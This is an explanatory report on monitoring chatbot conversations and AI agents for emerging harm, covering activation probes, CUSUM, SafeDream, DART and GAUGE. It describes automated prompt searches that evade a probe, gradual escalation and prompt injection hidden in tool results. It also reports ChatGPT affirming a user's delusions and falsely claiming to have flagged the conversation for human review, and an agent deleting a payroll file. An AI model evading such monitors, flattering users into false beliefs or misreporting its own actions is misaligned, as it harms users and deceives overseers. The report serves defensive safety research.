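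Only someone who runs the model can use a probe. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether AI agents leak passwords and other credentials. The prototype has to drop its activation component when the agent uses a closed model. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model usually can't use probes either.

A probe's weights apply only to the activations of the model it was trained on, so developers have to fit and calibrate a new probe for each new model. Closely related versions can be an exception. In a study by He and colleagues, probes trained on ordinary models still had an AUROC of about 0.99 when used unchanged after fine-tuning had taught the models to converse in cipher. A probe's direction also depends on how developers collect the activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compared using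 the last token with taking the maximum over all tokens. At the same layer, the two methods gave almost unrelated directions, although both separated harmful from harmless prompts.

An attacker who can test prompts against a probe may be able to avoid it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would get past it. The probe blocked none of the resulting attacks, because the search had found wordings that the probe scored as harmless.

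A detector can fail in real conversations without any such effort. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a related method that uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given answer more likely, in this case an answer that begins with agreement. The method compares the gradient for a user's messages with the typical gradient for harmful prompts.

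The detector distinguished human-written multi-turn attacks from harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were artificial, but only 0.76 when they were real. A threshold that had flagged 9% of the artificial harmless conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Scoring each message separately worked better (0.81) than scoring all the user's messages together (0.74), seemingly because harmless messages diluted the signal. On a second model, every version of the detector performed close to chance.

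Gradual escalation was even harder to detect. Sheta and colleagues had an automated attacker start with neutral questions and slowly narrow the subject, and kept the 149 conversations in which it succeeded. The AUROC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for groups of three, which means the attacks tended to look more harmless than ordinary conversations. The detector read only the user's messages, but the harmful content was in the replies. A probe that also reads the replies could well do better, so this result mostly shows the limits of testing on user messages alone.

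### The topic or the turn of events?

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the harmful examples are about malware and the harmless ones are about recipes, it can separate them by topic alone. Its score will then rise when a conversation reaches a sensitive subject, which may happen well before the turning point or in a conversation that has none.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested how much probes depend on the topic. He trained probes for five open models in the usual way, to separate openly harmful requests from everyday ones. On new requests of roughly the same kinds, the AUROC was at least 0.996. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar wording, where one in each pair asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. The AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes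 caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

The harmful request still scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. This ordering is of limited use because a single threshold has to work across all pairs. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. Both pairs are ordered correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one that scored 0.8.

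The activations did contain the distinction, since probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered it in all three models he tested. Simple classifiers that used only the words also lost accuracy on the pairs, so much of the problem comes from the training data. The remedy is to match harmful and harmless examples by topic, as the Wikipedia researchers did for arguments. Alotaibi and Ahmed give another reason to check for this problem. A probe on an early layer of their model separated two collections of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

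These experiments used single requests, but they suggest what would happen in the pensioner conversation. If a probe has learned the topic of bank fraud, its score might rise at turn 1 and stay high, whether the user is the fraudster or the bank employee. If it detects the turning point instead, its score should stay low until it rises at turn 4, when the user wants readers not to check with their branch.

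A probe is more likely to react even earlier when the model's behaviour is about to change, as in persona drift or when it is becoming too agreeable, than when the user's is, as with a patient fraudster. The activations determine which tokens the model is likely to write next, so they contain information about its coming reply, but none about the user's plans beyond what the text reveals. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation between a model's position on the Assistant Axis and later harmful replies, which is consistent with this, although the models had been told to play a role.

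A direct test would stop many conversations on the same topic at the same turn, while they still look harmless, and let the model continue each several times with a simulated user. If a probe separated the conversations that usually end badly from those that usually end well better than a text-only classifier did, it would be detecting more than the topic. The Gemini tests scored complete inputs, Anthropic's tests counted an alarm at any point in the reply as a success, and *AERIC* measured its warnings in tokens, so none of them shows whether a probe can do this.

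## How do change-point methods turn weak signals into an alarm?

A text classifier or an activation probe can give every turn a risk score, but in a drifting conversation each score may be too low to justify an alarm on its own. Change-point detection, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, aims to detect a change in the process producing the data as soon as possible, while the data are still arriving.

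The simplest method, the Shewhart chart, comes from factory quality control. It compares each new measurement with a limit and ignores earlier ones, much like a filter that scores one message at a time. In 1954 the statistician Ewan Page published an alternative, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

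### From likelihood ratios to a running sum

Suppose that risk scores follow one distribution, f₀, while a conversation is harmless, and another, f₁, once it has begun to drift. The evidence in a single score x is its log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

If a score is twice as likely in a drifting conversation as in a harmless one, ℓ is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it is half as likely, ℓ is about −0.69. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey of the field, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that ℓ is negative on average before the change and positive after it. A running total of these values therefore tends to fall while the conversation is harmless and to rise once it drifts.

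A plain total would make a poor alarm, because after fifty harmless turns it would be far below zero and would need many bad turns to climb back. Page therefore measured how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. This is the same as resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + ℓ(xₜ)), with G(0) = 0

Operators rarely know f₀ and f₁, but a classifier's score can replace them. If r is an accurate probability that a turn comes from a drifting conversation, Bayes' rule gives

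log [r / (1 − r)] = ℓ(x) + log(prior odds)

where the prior odds are the odds of drift among the turns in the training data. Solving for ℓ(x) and putting it into Page's formula gives the usual practical form of CUSUM:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + evidence − allowance)

The evidence from each turn is the log-odds of its risk score, and a turn raises the sum only if its evidence exceeds a level called the allowance. For an accurate classifier, the allowance should equal the log of the prior odds, which are the odds that a turn in the training data came from a drifting conversation. If about 14% of those turns did, the allowance should be about −1.8.

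### The sum in the pensioner conversation

Suppose a classifier gives the first seven turns of the pensioner conversation the scores below. The allowance is −1.8 and the threshold is 2.5.

| Turn | Risk score | Log-odds | Log-odds minus allowance | Sum G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −1.99 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −2.44 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
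| 5 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 0.35 | −0.62 | 1.18 | 2.55 (alarm) |
| 7 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 1.60 | 4.15 |

The alarm comes at turn 6, one turn before the compliance point, although no score reaches 0.5. A filter that flags any single score of 0.35 or more would also have reacted at turn 6, but it would flag every harmless conversation with one odd message at that score. In CUSUM, one such message adds 1.18 to the sum, and two ordinary turns that score 0.10 each then bring it down to about 0.4.

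The sum also estimates when the change happened. It was last at zero at turn 3, so the estimated change is at turn 4, which is the turning point. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which runs CUSUM over the tokens of a single prompt, describes this as a standard rule. A human reviewer could save some time by starting to read at turn 4.

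### The best possible detector, under strict assumptions

CUSUM is popular partly because mathematicians have proved that it has the shortest expected delay, in the worst case, of any method with at least the same average time between false alarms. Gary Lorden proved this in 1971 for the limit as false alarms become rare, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes his proof as the first result of its kind. In 1986 George Moustakides proved it for any false alarm rate, with a slight modification of the formula.

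The theory also predicts how long the delay will be. When false alarms are rare, it is roughly

delay ≈ log(average turns between false alarms) / average evidence per turn after the change

If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 turns, and each turn after the change adds an average of 1 to the sum, the detection delay is about 6.9 turns, so even the best detector would miss many short attacks. CUSUM is most impressive on long streams of data. Xie and colleagues show it detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot, after 60 observations.

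The proofs assume that the scores are independent, that they follow f₀ until the change and f₁ from then on, and that both distributions are known, but none of these assumptions holds in a conversation.

The scores in a conversation aren't independent, because each side responds to the other. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Yao Xie, 2026) points out that users choose prompts based on earlier replies and that each reply depends on the whole history. Suppose a novelist discusses a crime plot and every turn scores 0.25. Each turn adds 0.70 to the sum, so with the settings above the alarm goes off at the fourth turn. Four independent scores of 0.25 would be good evidence of drift, but these four all reflect the same fact, that the user is writing about crime.

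Operators can estimate the harmless distribution from ordinary traffic, but it changes whenever a user changes topic, such as from recipes to chemistry homework. They can estimate the harmful distribution, f₁, only from attacks they have already seen. If a conversation drifts gradually, f₁ is not fixed.

CUSUM also works best when the evidence persists after the change, which it may not. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point in a reply where a model starts making things up, cites a finding that the first invented token is much easier to detect (AUROC near 0.8) than the later ones (near 0.5). A fraudster who makes one revealing request at turn 4 and then asks for help with a table could leave a similar pattern.

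Yao Xie suggests defining a change in terms of how each score depends on the conversation so far, instead of assuming a fixed distribution. This would help with the novelist, whose score of 0.25 would no longer count as new evidence once the earlier conversation predicted it. However, this requires a model of how harmless conversations usually continue, and the original proof doesn't cover errors in that model. CUSUM remains a sensible rule for conversations, but its false alarm rate has to be measured rather than derived from theory.

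### SafeDream: adding imagined futures

SafeDream, the system for which Yan and colleagues introduced the detection lead measure, combines CUSUM with activations and a simulation of what might happen next. It runs after each user message and before the model replies:

1. The system records the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 19, which are 3,584 numbers.
2. It measures them along five directions that earlier research linked to refusing harmful requests. A small network extracts another 64 numbers, and the resulting list of 69 is called the safety state.
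3. Another small network turns the safety state into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of this score go into CUSUM.
4. If the sum reaches the threshold, the system raises an alarm. If the sum is in a "gray zone" just below the threshold, the system simulates possible futures before deciding.

The simulation uses a network that predicts the next safety state from the earlier states and the user's next message. It produces eight futures of three turns each with user messages drawn at random from attacks in the training data, and another eight with messages from harmless conversations. The system doesn't write replies, since it only needs the predicted safety states. It continues the CUSUM through each future, compares the average final value of the two groups, and raises the alarm if the gap is large.

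In the pensioner example, the sum of 1.37 at turn 5 might fall in the gray zone. If the attack futures ended with an average sum of 6 and the harmless ones with 1, the gap of 5 could trigger the alarm at turn 5 instead of turn 6. The gap resembles the pivotal-moment score for crisis counselling because both measure how much depends on what comes next, but the gap adds no evidence about who the user is.

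Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with five guards, which are separate classifiers that judge every turn on its own, and with three methods that retrain the model to resist attacks. For the retrained models, they counted a refusal as an alarm. The table shows some of the results. Its AUROC and false-alarm figures come from the main test set, XGuard-Train.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms per conversation | Lead, XGuard-Train | Lead, SafeDialBench | Lead, SafeMTData |
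|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (guard) | 0.650 | 22.4% | −0.53 | −0.89 | −0.68 |
| GuardReasoner (guard) | 0.726 | 14.7% | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.39 |
| SelfDefend (guard) | 0.818 | 22.0% | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.35 |
| TARS (retrained model) | 0.895 | 5.9% | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| SafeDream | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

SafeDream was the only system to warn more than one turn ahead on average, and all five guards were late on all three test sets. But the comparison put the guards at a disadvantage. WildGuard judged the model's replies, as did the classifiers that set the compliance point, so it had little chance of warning before that point. The guards also ran with their standard settings, while SafeDream had trained on other conversations from the same test sets.

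Removing one part of SafeDream at a time shows what each contributes on XGuard-Train.

| Version | Lead in turns | Attacks caught | False alarms per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without imagined futures | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| With imagined attacks but no harmless futures | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| Without the network that predicts safety states | 0.30 | 83.0% | 9.8% |
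| Without the five refusal directions | 0.33 | 78.8% | 15.5% |

CUSUM delays the system's warnings. Without it, the lead is 0.38 turns longer and the system catches more attacks, but the false-alarm rate per conversation rises from 7.9% to 13.8%. A stricter threshold on single scores might also have reduced false alarms, but Yan and colleagues do not report that comparison. The comparison matters because a single well-calibrated threshold can perform about as well as sequential tests. Most of the early warning came from the imagined futures, and comparing them with harmless futures prevented many false alarms.

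Two results are hard to reconcile. A network that looked at each turn separately had an AUROC of only 0.517. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that single turns reveal almost nothing. Yet they also say that SafeDream without its prediction network effectively judges single turns, and that version caught 83.0% of attacks with a 9.8% false alarm rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.75. The setups may have differed, but it is unclear how much of SafeDream's success depends on following the conversation over time.

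The test conversations are a bigger concern. Those in XGuard-Train average about five turns, so they provide little evidence about long chats. GPT-4o wrote the harmless ones, matching each to an attack by topic and approximate length. A detector could still learn to tell GPT-4o's harmless users from another system's simulated attackers. Artificial controls can also hide false alarms, as happened with the gradient-based detector that Sheta and colleagues tested.

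### Why harmless chats can push the sum up

SafeDream's allowance is the average log-odds in harmless conversations, so an average harmless turn leaves the sum unchanged. The sum stays near zero only in short harmless conversations, although Yan and colleagues conclude that it does so in harmless conversations generally.

The problem is the reset at zero. With this allowance, a harmless turn is about as likely to raise the sum as to lower it. The increases accumulate, but decreases stop at zero, so the sum tends to wander upwards. Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process*, give an exact formula for its average:

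average of G(n) = Σ (1/k) × average of max(0, Sₖ), for k = 1 to n

Sₖ is the total of the first k steps, without resets. If the steps are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each term is about 0.4/√k, and the average sum grows roughly as 0.8√n.

The table compares this allowance with one that is half a standard deviation higher. The higher allowance lowers the sum a little at an average harmless turn. The units are standard deviations of the log-odds. The last two rows use a standard approximation.

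| | Allowance equal to the harmless average | Allowance half a standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum after 5 turns | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Average sum after 20 turns | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Average sum after 100 turns | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Average turns until a false alarm, threshold 5 | about 38 | about 940 |
| Average turns until a false alarm, threshold 10 | about 125 | about 141,000 |

After five turns the two versions differ by less than one standard deviation, so a test on short conversations might miss the problem. By turn 100, the sum without a downward pull has usually passed a threshold of 5. Doubling the threshold roughly triples the time until a false alarm in this version, but multiplies it by about 150 in the version with the higher allowance.

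The remedy is to set the allowance between the harmless average and the harmful one. If both kinds of score are normally distributed with the same spread, the allowance derived from the likelihood ratio is exactly halfway between the two averages. In the pensioner example, the log-odds of the first three turns average −2.21, so an allowance of −1.8 lowers the sum by about 0.4 at a typical harmless turn. However, a higher allowance also reduces what each harmful turn adds, which can delay the alarm.

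*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* measures how unpredictable each token of a prompt is, standardises the values and, like SafeDream, sets the allowance to zero. Lowering the allowance to −0.5, so that ordinary text pushes the sum up, improved the results for all six models tested. This can work when every prompt is fairly short and the threshold is tuned to such prompts, but it would fail in a conversation with no fixed end.

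Even with a well-chosen allowance, longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm, as with other monitors that score every turn. If a CUSUM monitor flags 7.9% of harmless five-turn conversations, it will flag at least 28% of harmless twenty-turn ones, assuming that the scores of harmless turns are independent and follow the same distribution. Developers therefore have to set the threshold based on the longest conversations they expect.

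### Adding up shifts in activations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, describe DART, a monitor for AI agents that adds up changes in activations instead of risk scores. It records the agent's activations at one layer each time a new piece of text arrives, such as a user message or the contents of a file. The change since the previous recording is a list of numbers, δ. DART takes the dot product of δ with a direction u that separates harmful changes from harmless ones, and adds up the results:

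A(t) = δ₀·u + δ₁·u + … + δₜ·u

This sum "telescopes", which means that the intermediate values cancel. If the agent's position along u goes from 0 to 2, then to 1 and then to 4, the changes are 2, −1 and 3. They add up to 4, which is simply the last position minus the first. In general,

A(t) = (latest activations − starting activations) · u

The starting activations come from the agent's system prompt, so they are the same in every run with that prompt. When DART is running, its alarm is therefore equivalent to a linear probe on the latest activations. Unlike CUSUM, DART doesn't track how the run got there. Two runs with the same latest activations get the same score, even if one changed steadily and the other changed suddenly at the end. However, the latest activations may still contain information about earlier turns.

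Because the score is a sum, its largest term indicates which piece of text contributed most. When DART raises an alarm, it quotes that text in a reminder to the agent. Ordinary activity can be a problem, because every harmless step moves the activations a little, and these movements add up in the score if they have a component along u.

Wang and colleagues tested this with agents that read files and web pages in which an attacker had hidden instructions. On average, a run had 6.7 pieces of text, of which only 1.8 contained a hidden instruction. For Qwen3-8B, one of six models tested, each harmless piece lowered the sum by 12.7 on average. After five of them, the sum would be around −64, so a hidden instruction that added 30 would still leave it far below zero. With the original direction, the AUROC for whole runs was only 0.57 to 0.71 across the six models.

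Wang and colleagues adjusted u to remove the ordinary movement. They started with the average harmful change minus the average harmless change. They removed the part of u that points along the average harmless change, so that a typical harmless step scores about zero, and then removed the main directions in which harmless steps vary. These adjustments raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.98. The share of attacks caught rose from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

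For Qwen3-8B, the improvement came mostly from removing the variation.

| Removed from the direction | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.712 | 33% | 0% |
| Average harmless change | 0.750 | 45% | 20% |
| Average and one direction of variation | 0.912 | 72% | 0% |
| Average and 15 directions of variation | 0.958 | 78% | 0% |

The removed directions mostly reflected routine features of a run. The average harmless change depended largely on how far the run had progressed. The main directions of variation separated user messages from tool results, and some of the smaller ones separated one tool from another. Text length explained little of the variation.

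No model raised a false alarm after the adjustment. But each test included only 40 harmless runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, by a bound that Şenol also uses. Wang and colleagues had set the threshold to allow false alarms in 10% of harmless runs.

In a second test set, attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and every turn brought the harm closer. The original direction separated the runs almost perfectly, and DART caught every attack with either direction. The adjustment still reduced false alarms from an average of 20% to 12% per run. Denoising therefore seems to matter most when a few harmful steps are hidden among many ordinary ones.

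### Alarms before anything has gone wrong

An alarm in a harmful run can be counted as a detection even if the attack didn't cause it. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the time of each alarm with the time of the first hidden instruction. With the original direction, the monitor raised alarms in four of the harmful runs of Qwen3-32B. All four were false alarms, because they came before the first hidden instruction, when the agent had read only harmless text.

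After the adjustment, 84% to 87% of the alarms in harmful runs came at or after the first hidden instruction. If the same is true for a model that caught 78% of attacks, it caught only about two thirds of all attacks after they had begun. The remaining alarms were premature, but they would have increased the average detection lead.

SafeDream's results need the same check. Its lead and false alarm rate both rose when Yan and colleagues removed CUSUM, as we would expect if some of the additional lead came from premature alarms. The check is harder when a user escalates gradually, because nobody can point to a first hidden instruction. In the pensioner example, an alarm at turn 2 would have a lead of 5 even though it came before the first real clue.

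An alarm can go off at the right time for the wrong reason. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful instruction in a tool result with a harmless one, a version of their direction flagged 98% of the harmless instructions, compared with 100% of the harmful ones. It mainly detected inserted instructions, harmful or not. This is still useful for an agent, since the web pages it reads shouldn't be giving it instructions. But in a chat, where users normally give instructions, the same signal would mean little.

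A similar detector was also much weaker when the agent chose an unsafe action without anyone having inserted anything. For the more capable models, its AUROC on new cases was at most 0.65 to 0.71. DART might therefore have trouble with the office agent that deleted the only current payroll file.

Wang and colleagues also tried the original direction on ordinary chats, about five turns long, in which attackers approached a harmful goal through harmless-looking questions. It flagged at least 92% of the successful attacks for five of the six models, but only 14% for the sixth. False alarms averaged 11% per conversation. The direction needed no adjustment for these chats, probably because they had no tool results to add ordinary variation.

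### Detecting a change without knowing the distributions

Some newer methods don't require known distributions before and after the change. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) build one from confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable if it is calculated once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each observation, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true value. An operator can therefore check the interval after every turn without invalidating the guarantee.

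Their detector calculates two of these sequences for the average score, one working forwards from the first observation and the other backwards from the latest. If nothing has changed, both should contain the same average. After a change, the forward intervals settle around the old average and the backward ones around the new average. The detector raises an alarm as soon as the two no longer overlap. Without a change, the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 observations, or 498 for α = 0.001.

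The method works with any scores in a fixed range, such as risk scores between 0 and 1. Shekhar and Ramdas also describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the average gets worse, which is what a safety monitor needs. The scores don't all have to follow the same distribution, as long as their average is steady before the change and steady again after it. But the versions they describe still assume that the scores are independent, so the novelist's run of similar scores remains a problem.

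Not knowing the distributions also makes detection slower. In an example with normally distributed data, the average rose by 0.4 standard deviations at observation 800, and the alarm came at observation 1,264. Conversations are far shorter. With α = 0.01, an interval based on ten turns extends about 1.3 standard deviations to either side of its centre. If a conversation changed after turn 10, the average score would have to move by about 2.7 standard deviations for the two intervals to separate by turn 20. Even then, the method would guarantee an average of only 48 turns before a false alarm.

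A detector that learns what is normal from the conversation itself also needs enough harmless turns to learn from. As Shekhar and Ramdas point out, if the change comes right after the first observation, the data look almost the same as if nothing had changed. Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, reach a similar conclusion for a version of CUSUM that does not need to know the averages in advance. It tries every split of the data and compares the averages before and after. When the change is half as large, the method needs roughly four times as many observations before the change and takes about four times as long to detect it.

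This is a practical problem because some drift starts early, as in the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied. In Şenol's bookkeeping tasks, accuracy began to fall at turn 1, so the turns that should have defined normal behaviour were already part of the decline. Operators can avoid this by estimating the harmless average from other conversations, as SafeDream and DART do. But then an unusual user, such as the crime novelist, may look like a change as early as the first turn.

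Şenol also calculated how large a change must be to be detected within one conversation. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and a monitor tracks its accuracy over the last 20 turns. A single check with a 5% false alarm probability has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if accuracy falls by at least 24 percentage points. If the monitor checks at each of 67 turns and keeps the total false alarm probability at 5%, accuracy has to fall by at least 38 points. In simulations, CUSUM and similar detectors needed a drop of about 50 points to detect it within a single 100-turn conversation. Risk scores may reveal changes faster than right-or-wrong answers because they contain more detail.

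A method designed for long streams can easily fail in a conversation, as one of Şenol's monitors did. It averaged the last 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change in difficulty came at turn 34. A revised version without this restriction reacted sooner, but thresholds set for one model did not work reliably for two others.

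Combining conversations helps considerably. When Şenol's simulations averaged 18 conversations at the same turn, a drop of 10 points was enough. This suits the monitoring Yao Xie mainly has in mind, where an operator wants to know whether an update has changed how a whole system behaves. It would not help the forty pensioners, because the average does not show which conversation is drifting.

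## Can distress, dependence and delusion be noticed before harm?

In the pensioner conversation, a monitor can try to predict a specific event, the forty messages at turn 7. The conversation about numbers on receipts has no such turn. The user asks for nothing forbidden, and every reply is friendly. The model's agreement would be harmless in most chats, but here it strengthens the user's belief. The harm happens outside the chat, perhaps days later, so it may never appear in the transcript.

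Dependence, in which a user comes to rely on a chatbot for comfort or approval, is just as hard to identify. Dohnány et al. argue that the loop in which user and chatbot reinforce each other can also deepen the user's sense of a relationship with the chatbot and isolate the user further from other people.

A filter may find little to flag in a conversation before harm occurs. One example comes from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot playing a fictional character. According to Park and colleagues' description of the transcripts, the chatbot used no hateful language and gave no instructions for self-harm. When the boy wrote about leaving this world to be with the character, the chatbot responded with romantic affirmation.

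Even clinicians struggle to say at which turn a conversation goes wrong. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to users in crisis. When clinicians labelled individual turns, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.03, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When they judged whether the final reply in the same conversations met specific written criteria, kappa was 0.64. Rein and colleagues therefore withdrew their attempt to measure how replies worsen from turn to turn.

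Without reliable labels for turns, developers cannot train a monitor to find the turning point the way TurnGate learns to find the closure turn. They also cannot measure detection lead, because there is no agreed compliance point to count back from. The higher figure suggests that narrow questions, such as whether a reply endorses a claim without evidence, may work better than asking whether a turn is safe.

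### The Allan Brooks conversation

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took up more than 300 hours over about three weeks. ChatGPT convinced him that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger and that much depended on what he did next. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free of these beliefs.

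Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran some of OpenAI's classifiers on them. The classifiers came from a research project with MIT, and OpenAI had made them public. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the first version, a set of 25 classifiers that each use a language model to look for one emotional cue. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other twenty look for more specific cues, and six of them check the chatbot's messages for cues such as pet names or personal questions.

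Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

Those percentages do not show how early the signal appeared. ChatGPT might have agreed with everything from the first hour, or started normally and changed after a few days. The percentages also need to be compared with those from ordinary chats. If ChatGPT agreed just as readily with people planning a holiday, its agreement with Brooks would be poor evidence of a delusion.

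The formula for CUSUM's delay shows roughly how much this comparison matters. Suppose a classifier flags 85% of replies in delusional conversations, replies are independent, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 replies. The shares of replies it flags in ordinary chats, listed below, are invented.

| Share of ordinary replies flagged | Average evidence per reply after the change | Approximate delay |
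|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.13 | 3 replies |
| 30% | 0.65 | 11 replies |
| 60% | 0.15 | 46 replies |

Real replies depend on each other, so the true delays would probably be longer. But even a few hundred replies would be a small part of a million-word exchange. A weak classifier has time to accumulate evidence in a spiral that lasts for weeks, but not in an eight-turn attack. Detection speed was probably not the main obstacle in Brooks's case.

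The main obstacle seems to have been that nobody acted on the evidence. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and that the company was not yet searching chats for signs of psychological distress.

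When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". Neither claim was true, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a chat. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, he received general advice about chatbots making mistakes. His explicit report was much stronger evidence than any classifier score, but it did not seem to reach anyone who could act on it.

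Adler's reading is good evidence that usable signals existed and that the product failed to respond. But he studied this conversation because it had ended badly, and he knew the ending when he read it. One transcript is not enough to estimate a false alarm rate, and it does not show whether Brooks would have listened to a warning in the first week.

### Measuring the emotional direction of a reply

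The classifiers that Adler used read finished messages. GAUGE, the monitor that Park and colleagues proposed in 2025 and now present as a safeguard for children, reads the probabilities behind them. At each step of a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. GAUGE uses these to calculate the log-probability of each word in a fixed list of emotion words, including words that the model never writes. It averages these values over the whole reply, which gives a list z with one number per word, and compares z with a list of weights, λ:

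score = cos(λ, z) = (λ · z) / (|λ| × |z|)

The vertical bars denote a list's length as a vector. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the probabilities resemble those behind harmful replies. Park and colleagues found the weights, λ, using dialogues labelled as safe or harmful. They moved λ slightly towards the z of each harmful dialogue, scaled to length 1, and away from the z of each safe one.

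Suppose the list contains only "hopeless" and "hopeful", with weights of 0.6 and −0.8. One reply to a sad user has average log-probabilities of −5 for "hopeless" (a probability of about 0.7%) and −12 for "hopeful" (about 0.0006%). Its score is (−3 + 9.6)/13, or 0.51. A second reply has these values swapped and scores (−7.2 + 4)/13, or −0.25. With a threshold of zero, GAUGE flags only the first reply, even if neither reply contains either word.

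A second score is meant to catch conversations that stay bleak without getting bleaker. It measures how far each word's log-probability is above its usual level, multiplies each difference by the word's weight, and divides the total by the sum of the weights. The division looks unreliable, because negative weights can bring that sum close to zero or below it. In the example, the weights add up to −0.2, so a harmful reply would get a score with the wrong sign.

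Park and colleagues tested GAUGE with Llama 3.1 8B on DiaSafety, a collection of dialogues in which the harm mostly depends on context. In some, the reply overlooks a risk or agrees with a toxic remark. They compared GAUGE with methods that included two toxicity filters, HateBERT and ToxicBERT.

| Monitor | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAUGE, averaged over the reply | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.36 |
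| HateBERT | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Prompt that tells the model to refuse unsafe requests | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| ToxicBERT | 0.34 | 0.26 |

GAUGE had the highest AUROC, but 0.67 is still low. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because the published figures suggest that about 46% of the test dialogues were harmful. At that rate, a monitor that flagged every dialogue would have an F1 of 0.63.

GAUGE also blocked more than Llama Guard on MinorBench, a set of requests that are unsuitable for children. It let through 6% of 299 requests, while Llama Guard let through 97%. Since the model was supposed to refuse every request, the test does not measure how many harmless questions from children GAUGE would block.

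These tests also do not show whether GAUGE can give early warning, because Park and colleagues did not measure how many turns before harm the score rises. An operator could add up its scores across turns with CUSUM. If the scores of harmless and harmful turns are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to about 0.19 units of evidence per turn. With one false alarm per 1,000 turns, CUSUM would then take around 36 turns to detect a change. That could be fast enough for a spiral like Brooks's, but not for a crisis that develops in one evening.

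GAUGE adds only 2–3% to running time, so speed is not a major objection. A harder problem is that empathetic language can score as harmful. Park and colleagues acknowledge that "I understand why you feel hopeless" could score high, although a therapist might say it. The fixed word list may also miss slang and emojis, which teenagers often use.

### Recognising distress and acting on it

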